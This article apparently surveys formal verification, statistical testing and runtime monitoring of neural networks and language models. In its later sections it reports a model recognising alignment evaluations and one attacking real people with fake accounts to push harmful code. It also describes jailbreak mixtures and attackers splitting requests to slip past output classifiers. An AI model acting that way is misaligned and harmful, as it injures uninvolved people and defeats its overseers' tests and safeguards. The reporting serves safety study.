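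A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer queries, 77 more than the competition's winner. The designers of those queries had removed nearly every one with a known counterexample, so the scoring was unlikely to detect a false proof. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it gave ten faulty answers on other problems, so some of its proofs may be false. Another tool, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs and reports a proof if neither the samples nor a local search finds a violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound, but the competition credited it with 204 proofs.

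Some problem sets provide a better check. One consists of 100 networks built from logic puzzles whose answers the designers already knew, using a construction like the one in the proof of NP-completeness. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, solved all 100. Another set contains counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss, and the winner gave its only faulty answer on this set.

This matters for vibecheck, which came second and was written largely by AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Bak also helped organise the competition. The tool combines several established techniques with a branch-and-bound program for graphics processors that its creators think may be new. It scored 2,279 out of a possible 2,400 points, behind the winner's 2,344 and ahead of third place's 1,814.

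AI-written software can therefore compete with verifiers that research groups have developed over many years. It is encouraging that the competition found no errors in the software's results, but it may have missed some. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. An auditor could then trust the result without having to trust the tool, whether people or AI wrote it.

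### Training networks that are easier to prove

A developer can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training does this by including the limits from bound propagation in the loss. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3$, and each input may change by up to 0.1. The result can change by up to $0.1 \times (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6$. Large weights widen the interval at every layer, until the limits on the output are too loose to prove anything.

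For each training image, the algorithm computes such intervals for all the permitted changes at once. It calculates the loss from the lowest possible score for the correct category and the highest possible score for every other category. Reducing this loss favours networks with narrow intervals, which leave fewer undecided units for the verifier to split.

Interval limits exaggerate the danger, however, and training on them alone can make a network needlessly cautious. An attack errs in the other direction, because it may miss the worst change. A method called MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, combines the two:

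$$L = (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\,L_{\text{intervals}}$$

The developer chooses $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, to balance accuracy against ease of proof.

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. A permitted change of 8/255 means each colour value may shift by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

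| Data and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Regular | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Regular | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Regular | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

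These guarantees greatly reduce accuracy. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. At 8/255, the regular network got 57.19% right and was certified on only 35.49%. For about 20% of the images, it gave the right answer but the verifier found a permitted change that would make it wrong.

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the regular network's, but the difference comes from images that the verifier could not decide within the time limit. The verifier found a harmful change for about 11% of the images with either network, so a faster verifier might reverse the ranking.

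### Fixing one property and leaving three

Proof is often easier for models made of decision trees, which are common in lending and engineering. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and returns a fixed number at the end of each path. The model adds the numbers from all its trees. It therefore divides the inputs into a finite number of regions with a constant output in each, so a solver can search all of them for a violation.

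Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applied this approach to models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Each record gives the depth of the groundwater, the slope, the strength of the shaking and the distance to the nearest free face, such as a riverbank, towards which the ground can move. Kumar wrote four specifications:

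- **A:** If the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, the model does not predict sliding.
- **B:** Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- **C:** If the free face is more than 2.5 kilometres away and the shaking is below 0.35 g (35% of the acceleration due to gravity), the model does not predict sliding.
- **D:** The same as C, but only for almost flat ground.

The table shows the results for XGBoost and for explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which sum one curve per feature and one term per pair of features.

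| Model | Accuracy | Specifications proved | Specifications violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | None | A, B, C, D |
| XGBoost, monotonic in three features | 69.3% | B | A, C, D |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | None | A, B, C, D |
| EBM, monotonic in shaking only | 70.5% | B | A, C, D |
| EBM, monotonic in all four features | 67.2% | B, C, D | A |

The unconstrained XGBoost model was the most accurate, but it violated all four specifications. In one counterexample to B, increasing the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the predicted risk. Forcing the model to be monotonic fixed this, but the model still violated A, C and D because they limit the level of the predicted risk, and monotonicity only controls the direction in which it moves. For example, a model can lower its risk estimate steadily as the groundwater gets deeper and still predict sliding at 5.01 metres.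 The three remaining violations were not independent, since any model that violates D must also violate C.

Test data would hardly have revealed the violations of C and D, because only four of the 7,291 sites met the conditions in C and only one met those in D. Explaining individual predictions can also miss a violation. At one site with groundwater 5.65 metres deep, the unconstrained XGBoost model predicted a 91% chance of sliding, violating A. SHAP, a popular method for estimating how much each feature contributed to a prediction, ranked groundwater as the least important of the four features, so an engineer reading that explanation would have had little reason to suspect it.

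Kumar recommends a cycle of verifying a model, using the counterexamples to choose a correction, and verifying it again. The EBM with all four monotonic features came from such a correction. Its remaining violation was narrow, since it predicted a 50.3% chance of sliding at a groundwater depth of 5.003 metres. But its accuracy of 67.2% is not far above the 58% a model could achieve by never predicting sliding. None of Kumar's 33 models exceeded 80% accuracy while satisfying all the specifications.

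Most of this loss of accuracy comes from B. Requiring the EBM to be monotonic in shaking alone lowered its accuracy by almost 10 points. Satisfying the other three specifications could reduce accuracy much less. A developer could take a monotonic model and add a rule that returns "no sliding" whenever the conditions in A or C apply. All four specifications would then hold by construction, because such a rule never makes the predicted risk fall as shaking increases.

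## What can be certified about a large language model?

A language model is a network with fixed weights, so a verifier could in principle prove properties of it, as it can for a small classifier. So far, proofs have covered only parts of language models or very narrow questions about them. Broader certificates rely on random testing.

### More prompts than anyone can try

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. This allows about $10^{47}$ different prompts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, argue that such numbers defeat any black-box verifier, meaning one that sends prompts and reads outputs without examining the weights. They write the claim to be proved as

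$$\forall w \in D:\; R(M(w)) = 1$$

where $D$ is a set of prompts, $M(w)$ is the model's output for prompt $w$, and $R$ is 1 if the output is acceptable. If $D$ contains every prompt up to a given length, a sound verifier must in the worst case make a number of queries proportional to the size of $D$.

Suppose a verifier has tried every prompt except one and found every output acceptable. Another model could give the same outputs for those prompts and a dangerous one for the last. The verifier can't tell the two models apart, so if it declares the first safe, it will also issue a false proof that the second is safe. Choosing prompts at random hardly helps, because the verifier would have to try half of them to have an even chance of finding a single dangerous output.

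The argument does not apply to a verifier that analyzes the weights or to a tester who tolerates rare failures. Verifiers have proved properties of the collision-avoidance networks, which accept far too many inputs to try one by one. If 299 random trials produce no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, however many prompts exist.

Agarwal and colleagues propose restricting $D$ to prompts that follow a formal pattern, such as a bank's form in which only the amount and the country vary. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can represent such a pattern, so a verifier can reason about states instead of listing prompts. They also convert transformers into automata with numerical weights, but only transformers with one layer. The conversion fills a table with the model's output for every pairing of a beginning and an ending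 up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a maximum length of two tokens, the table would have about $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries.

### Why the limits become loose

A verifier that reads a transformer's weights has to bound its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. For each position in the text, an attention layer gives every token up to that point a score $s_i$ and a value $v_i$, and outputs a weighted average of the values:

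$$h = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}\, v_i}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose there are two tokens, both with a value of 1, and each score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The output is always 1 because the weights add to 1. Interval bounds show only that each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88, so they put the output between 0.24 and 1.76. Better methods track the link between the weights. But in a real model, the scores and values depend on the same prompt and multiply one another, and the excess width in each layer's bounds carries over to the next.

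Size alone does not explain why language models are hard to verify. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, fewer than the image classifier VGG16, which was easier to verify than much smaller vision transformers.

A developer could train a language model so that small changes in its input can cause only small changes in its output, which would tighten the bounds. Agarwal and colleagues object that this would also stop attention from switching sharply between tokens, an ability that many tasks require.

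Even with tight bounds, a verifier would need a formula for the property, and nobody has one for "helps someone build a weapon", just as nobody has one for "contains a pedestrian". Chatbots write one token at a time, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) points out that changing one token alters the probabilities of all later ones. A certificate designed for classifiers counts any change of token as a failure. It would reject an answer that opened with a different but harmless word, even though the important difference may be whether a later quantity is 2.2 or 2.3 grams.

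### How far proof has reached

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about the whole of GPT-2, but they cover only its prediction of the next token. The method tries to prove that small changes to a prompt's embedding, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, leave the most likely next token the same. Analysing all 50,257 possible tokens precisely would take too much computation, so the method analyses only the 20 most likely this way and uses a cruder bound for the rest. In one comparison on 50 inputs, 25 passed the precise check but failed the cruder bound. A small change to an embedding may not correspond to any rewording of the prompt.

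*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies real rewordings, but its proofs apply to individual layers. Researchers often interpret a language model through replacement networks, each trained to imitate part of a layer using a few active features that people can label. In one example, an auditor blocks a request because the active features concern growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the active features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

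To find how far a replacement can depart from the original layer, Ladner and Althoff enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a region. They then treat the layer and its replacement as one network that outputs the difference between them, and use a verifier to bound this difference. They obtained bounds for every layer of GPT-2, but the difference was substantial and grew in later layers. Retraining one replacement with the verifier's bounds in the loss reduced its bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 when words were swapped for synonyms. GPT-2 may be partly responsible, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

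These results do not combine into a proof about the whole model, which would require every possible output of one layer to fall within the region the verifier assumed for the next. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from sampled sentences because bounds carried forward from the prompt became too loose. At layer 6, the region was about five times too small for the proofs to connect. Even if the proofs connected at every layer, they would show only that the replacements were faithful, not that GPT-2's answers were safe.

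Narrower properties are easier to certify. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) develops formal guarantees that replacing words with synonyms will not change a model's prediction, for uses such as detecting toxic text. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces some attention heads in a GPT-2-sized model with short programs, then verifies a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, over a stated set of 1,280 prompts. A tester could run all 1,280 prompts, so the proof adds only a guarantee about how the circuit produces its answers.

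### Checking the likely answers

Another approach fixes the prompt and examines the answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a chatbot usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a tree of likely answers in four steps:

1. Take the most probable next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%, or their number reaches a cap.
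2. Put all the remaining probability into a single branch marked "other", and do not explore it.
3. Repeat this for each token kept, until the answers reach a set length.
4. Label each text in the tree with a program that, for example, counts gendered words, and have a model checker calculate the probability of reaching a text with a given label.

For Google's Gemma, three tokens were enough on average to reach 90% of the probability at each step. Ten steps with three tokens each give 59,049 texts, which a computer can handle. But if each step keeps exactly 90% of the probability, ten steps keep only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. If no text in the tree were biased, that would then prove only that the chance of a biased answer is at most 65%. Raising the threshold to 99% would lower this limit to about 10%, but would require a much larger tree.

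Unlikely answers matter because a system that picks tokens at random will eventually produce some of them. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Stathatos et al., 2026) analyses models that generate engineering plans and molecules, and calculates how much probability a model gives to outputs that never appear when the system always takes the most likely token. Some of these outputs are correct plans, so random selection can help if another program checks the results.

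### Sampling prompts and judging answers

A tester can cover more than one prompt by defining a distribution of prompts and bounding the failure rate over it. Lumos, which Chaudhary and colleagues used to test Qwen-VL, is a programming language for writing such distributions. A Lumos program describes possible situations as a graph, picks part of it at random, and turns that part into a prompt. A separate program, called a judge, checks whether the model's answer is acceptable. Lumos repeats this with independent samples and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval to bound the failure rate.

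In one driving test, the program chooses at random whether a barrier blocks the road. A simulator draws the scene, and the model has to say whether the vehicle must stop. The program's choice determines the correct answer, so the judge only compares two pieces of text, the model's answer and the correct one. The table shows 95% intervals for the share of correct answers, based on 200 scenes per test.

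| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? (always yes) | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Must the vehicle stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Is a building in the way? (always no) | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Chaudhary and colleagues describe Qwen2-VL's wrong answers about right turns in the rain as unsafe, but the road was always clear, so the model wrongly advised against a turn that the car could have made. Llava's result on stopping in clear weather looks more worrying. Its answers were correct less often than chance, and in one scene it described the road as clear when there was a barrier ahead.

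Lumos can also generate conversations. One program links harmful questions with similar meanings and follows the links from one question to the next. If the model refuses, the next question is further from the harmful goal, and if it complies, the next is closer. OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether the answers are safe.

Chaudhary and colleagues combined sampling with calculation to test whether language models leak private information. They took ten requests for email addresses from the Enron email collection and sampled 50 prompts for each by placing random mixtures of jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to defeat a model's safety training, before the request. For each prompt, a tool called Beaver calculated lower and upper limits on the total probability of all answers that keep the address private, and therefore on the chance of a leak. Beaver can stop following an answer once it reveals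 an address, because later text cannot undo the leak, and this makes the calculation feasible. Averaged over all the prompts, the chance of a leak was between 24% and 48% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 and between 10% and 61% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

The 95% confidence level applies to each request separately, not to the average of the ten. The figures cover every answer the model could give, regardless of how the system picks tokens. When Chaudhary and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt at the default settings, apparently 94% to 99% of answers contained no leak. A certificate for a chatbot should therefore state which weights the system uses and how it picks tokens.

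### Prompts outside the distribution

A bound for one distribution of prompts extends to another only if no kind of prompt is much more common in the second than in the first. A developer can rarely guarantee this, because users can type anything. A small change of topic can matter. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to 800 general questions, but it did give misaligned answers when asked about a fishing trip.

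The privacy test is similarly limited. Its jailbreak mixtures combine parts of known attacks with short instructions such as "Never include warnings". A new kind of attack cannot appear in the sample, so the certificate does not cover it. Few ordinary users begin a request with a jailbreak, so the 24% figure does not measure how often they would receive private addresses.

Even within the distribution, a low failure rate offers little protection against a persistent attacker. If one in 1,000 randomly drawn jailbreaks works, a program that keeps drawing new ones will find one that works after about 1,000 attempts on average, and the attacker can then reuse it.

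### When the judge is wrong

The interval describes the judge's verdicts, which may differ from the truth. Suppose a fraction $p$ of answers is harmful, and the judge misses a fraction $m$ of these and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones. The share of answers it flags is then

$$q = p\,(1-m) + (1-p)\,f$$

Since the last term cannot be negative, $p$ is at most $q/(1-m)$. If testing shows that $q$ is below 1% and the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the true rate could be almost 2%. But a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers would give a perfectly safe model a measured failure rate of 5%.

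More test prompts do not correct these errors. People have to check the judge's work, which takes a lot of reading when harm is rare. If 1% of answers are harmful, reviewers must read about 10,000 to find 100 harmful ones. They cannot save time by reading only the flagged answers, because these exclude the harmful answers that the judge missed.

How much this matters depends on the judge. A simulator has a record of whether it drew a barrier. One judge used with Lumos detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", so it would wrongly count an answer as a refusal if the answer apologised and then gave the instructions. Language models can judge meaning, but Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that such judges favour models related to them. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the judge's accuracy, and consider designing a flawless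 judge an open problem. They also require the judge to carry nothing over from one answer to the next and to stay the same throughout the test. A commercial model may change during the test if its provider updates it.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, presents a system that divides an answer into claims and proves that those contradicted by the retrieved documents carry less than a permitted weight. This addresses cases such as a medical recommendation that scores 95% for support in the documents, although a drug label among them contradicts one of its claims. A model still decides whether a document contradicts a claim, and the certificate is explicitly conditional on its judgments. In a test with contradictions inserted on purpose, the system caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers.

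### Models that recognise tests

All these statistical certificates assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, has found reason to doubt this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

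If a model can detect signs of a test, test inputs differ from those met in use, because they contain signs that ordinary inputs lack. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 trials without a failure, and the model identifies 96% of them as tests. The usual calculation gives a failure rate below 0.1%. But if the model never identifies an input as a test in ordinary use, only the other 120 trials are comparable, and the same calculation gives a rate below 2.5%. If the model identified every trial as a test, the trials would put no limit on its failure rate in use. A proof that covered every input would not have this weakness, because it would include inputs that do not look like tests.

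The calculation describes the worst case, since a model may suspect a test and behave no differently. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts were scored as showing that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for unclear wording and for giving almost no estimate of how much this awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour.

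In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve harmful code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

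Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to awareness of the test. A tester could calculate a separate bound from the trials in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test, but some models may recognise a test without saying so.

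## Can a monitor enforce a constraint while the system runs?

A runtime monitor watches a system in use and warns, blocks or takes over when the system is at risk of breaking a constraint. Because it checks behavior during use, it can still work when a model behaves better in tests than in use. It also only has to handle the situations that arise, while a verifier must cover every possible input.

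### Switching to a backup

The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts: a capable controller that nobody has verified, a simple backup, and a switch between them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a version that repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates the state to which this action would lead.
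3. It checks whether the backup could keep the system safe from that state onwards.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over.

Take the car from the first certificate, whose brakes act after half a second, slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and must stop it 5 metres before an obstacle. The backup simply brakes fully. At speed $v$ it needs a distance of

$$0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{10} + 5$$

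which is 55 metres at 20 metres per second. The table shows three decisions by a monitor that runs every tenth of a second, for a car travelling at that speed.

| Distance now | Proposed action | State after 0.1 seconds | Distance the backup would need | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.5 m | Gain 3 m/s every second | 55.5 m away at 20.3 m/s | 56.4 m | Backup takes over |
| 57.5 m | Hold speed | 55.5 m away at 20 m/s | 55 m | Action allowed |
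| 55.5 m | Hold speed | 53.5 m away at 20 m/s | 55 m | Backup takes over |

In the last case the backup starts 55.5 metres away and stops the car with 5.5 metres to spare. A monitor that intervened only after a breach would act too late. At 30 metres the car has not yet broken the rule, but even under full braking it would hit the obstacle at 14 metres per second.

Every action the monitor allows leads to a state from which the backup can still stop the car. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the learned controller proposes, and a developer can replace that controller without repeating the proof. If other vehicles are moving, the monitor must account for everywhere they could go. The method in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) switches to the backup when the positions the car could reach overlap with an obstacle or with positions another vehicle could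 reach.

A weaker backup leaves the learned controller less freedom. If the designer assumed wet-road braking of 4 m/s², the backup would need 65 metres and would interrupt sooner on dry roads too. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this loss of freedom for mobile robots by choosing among several backups and recalculating the safe region as the context changes. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

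In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. The design in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead returns control to the neural network and retrains it after it proposes an unsafe action. Returning control too early can make the system switch rapidly between controllers, which Hobbs and colleagues warn can wear out its moving parts.

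### Collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16 fighter has carried a system of this kind since 2014, though it overrides a human pilot instead of a learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

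In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS took over as the instructor radioed for the third time, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots can switch the system off, and one said a single false activation would probably make them do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an intervention would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

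Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and both counts appear to be several years old. The laboratory states that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but they do not show how often it failed to act or acted needlessly. It is designed to stay inactive in some conditions, such as during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a component it depends on fails. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* reported that work to expand and upgrade it was under way.

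### Shields and barrier functions

A system that learns by trial and error can do damage before it has learned to be safe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, protect it with a shield, which restricts its actions both during training and afterwards. The designer writes the constraint in temporal logic and supplies a simplified model of the surroundings. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move. It finds the set $W$ of states from which the system can avoid breaking the constraint for ever. The shield enforces this condition:

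$$\text{allow action } a \text{ in state } s \iff \text{every possible next state is in } W$$

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow could add 6 litres. It also makes the system open the valve before the level falls below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. Within these limits, the learner can search for the settings that use the least energy.

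A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or it can replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. In the second design the learner may never stop choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Either way, the guarantee depends on the simplified model. If the real inflow reached 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overflow the tank.

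Control barrier functions suit quantities that change smoothly, such as speed. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is zero or positive in safe states, and a monitor permits only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha(h) \ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ is zero at $h=0$ and increases with $h$. The system may approach the edge of the safe region, but ever more slowly, and at the edge $h$ may not fall at all.

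For the car, let $d$ be the distance left before the 5-metre margin, and ignore the delay in the brakes. A suitable function is $h = d - v^2/10$, the distance that would remain after full braking. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition limits the acceleration $a$ to

$$a \le 5\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right)$$

| Distance left at 20 m/s | Value of $h$ | What the condition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 72 m | 32 | Gain at most 3 m/s every second |
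| 60 m | 20 | Do not speed up |
| 50 m | 10 | Lose at least 2.5 m/s every second |
| 40 m | 0 | Brake fully |

The monitor picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever the car is in the safe region, so a permitted action always exists there. The monitor intervenes slightly earlier than a Simplex switch, but passengers would find it smoother, because the switch would do nothing until about 40 metres and then brake as hard as possible.

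Finding a suitable $h$ for a complicated machine is hard, so researchers often train a neural network to represent it. They then have to prove that the network satisfies the condition everywhere. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, instead check the condition during use, and only in the region that the system could reach soon. This can require far fewer checks. For example, with ten grid points per dimension, covering a six-dimensional space takes a million points, while following a single path through it takes about ten.

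This approach works only if the check is fast enough. If the monitor observes the system every $\varepsilon$ seconds and the emergency response takes $h_s$ seconds, each check must cover the next $2\varepsilon + h_s$ seconds and finish within $\varepsilon$ seconds. The car needs 4.5 seconds to stop, so if the monitor observes it ten times a second, each check must cover the next 4.7 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds.

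### Which constraints a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it before it breaks a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule whose violation always becomes certain after a finite number of steps, whatever happens next. For example, a monitor can enforce the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file, by remembering whether the program has read a file and then blocking any attempt to send.

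No finite history can prove a violation of the rule that every request must eventually receive an answer, because the answer could still come however long a request has waited. Setting a maximum wait of ten seconds turns the rule into a safety property, but halting the program at the tenth second would not produce the answer. Monitors that can also insert actions can enforce more than Schneider's. To meet a deadline, the system needs a backup that can respond in time.

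Schneider's other example is a ban on leaking information. Whether a program obeys it depends on what the program would have done with different secrets. The loan model's monotonicity is similar because it involves comparing two decisions. A monitor that reruns the model on altered applications checks only the alterations it tries.

A limit on a failure rate is not a safety property either, because a run of failures could happen by chance even when the rate is within the limit. A monitor could enforce a cap of five failures in any 1,000 decisions if it can recognise a failure before the decision takes effect. But this is a different constraint, and a system with an acceptable failure rate would sometimes reach the cap by chance.

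### Monitors that warn

A monitor that cannot block a violation can still warn someone. Some laws require developers to keep monitoring a product after sale. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies and finds that methods for tracking accuracy and changes in the data are more mature than those for responsible use, which includes fairness. The right answers are often unavailable while a system runs, so engineers commonly watch for changes in its inputs or predictions instead.

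One kind of monitor checks for inputs unlike the training data. A simple version flags any image for which the network's highest category score is low. In 2017 Liang, Li and Srikant tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set so that 95% of ordinary test images passed. The simple version missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, which came from TinyImageNet. Their improved method, ODIN, missed 4.3%.

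Even the better detector would produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs were rare. If 100 of 100,000 images were unfamiliar, it would correctly flag about 96 and wrongly flag about 5,000. If a car handed control to its driver at every warning, the driver would soon ignore the warnings, much like the pilots who would switch off Auto GCAS.

In *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) look for arithmetic relationships that hold throughout the training data. They trained a model on daytime flights only to predict flight delays. For these flights, the arrival time minus the departure time minus the duration is nearly zero (between −5 and 5 minutes in four sample records). For an overnight flight that leaves at 22:30, lands at 06:10 and takes 458 minutes, it is −1,438 minutes, because the clock has passed midnight. The model's average error on overnight flights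 was more than four times its error on daytime flights.

The method searches the training data for combinations of columns that hardly vary, and it needs neither the model nor the correct outputs. It can flag a flight as soon as its record arrives. But an overnight flight that it flags breaks no rule that people care about, because the mined constraint only describes the data the model was trained on.

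Fairness monitors take much longer to reach a verdict, because they have to estimate rates. In 2023 Henzinger, Karimi, Kueffner and Mallik presented monitors that update a bound on unfairness in under a millisecond after each decision. Most of the delay comes from waiting for enough decisions. Consider a lender that allows a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, when the true gap is 10. After $n$ independent decisions for each group, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives this lower limit on the true gap, with confidence $1-\delta$:

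$$\text{measured gap} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

If the measured gap equals the true one, a single check at 95% confidence detects the breach after about 1,200 decisions per group. A monitor that checks after every decision must divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all its checks. One common way to divide it raises the number needed to about 8,400 per group. Checking only after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 decisions and so on lowers it to 2,000. A lender that handles 100 applications a week from each group would then need 20 weeks to detect the breach.

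Equal error rates are even harder to monitor. The lender may wait years to learn who defaults, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Filtering what a language model writes

Constrained decoding works like a shield for text. Before the model picks each token, a program removes every token that would make the required format impossible to complete, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that training alone made a version of GPT-4o follow complicated data formats 93% of the time in its tests, and that constrained decoding raised this to 100%. The guarantee can still fail if the answer reaches a length limit before it is complete.

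The method controls the form of an answer but not whether it is true, and it can hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model would start its answer with "I" (as in "I cannot tell") with 90% probability, "yes" with 6% and "no" with 4%. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the system will answer "yes" 60% of the time, and a reader will see no sign that the model was uncertain.

A formal grammar cannot define harmful meaning, so developers use trained classifiers to detect it. In 2025 Anthropic described classifiers that screen both the user's request and the model's answer, and can stop an answer partway through. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In a public jailbreaking contest that February, four participants still got past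 all eight levels.

Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces or had the model disguise its answer, so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous on its own. In January 2026 Anthropic presented a version that judges the answer together with the conversation. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and held up well in 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, though these measurements do not guarantee future performance.

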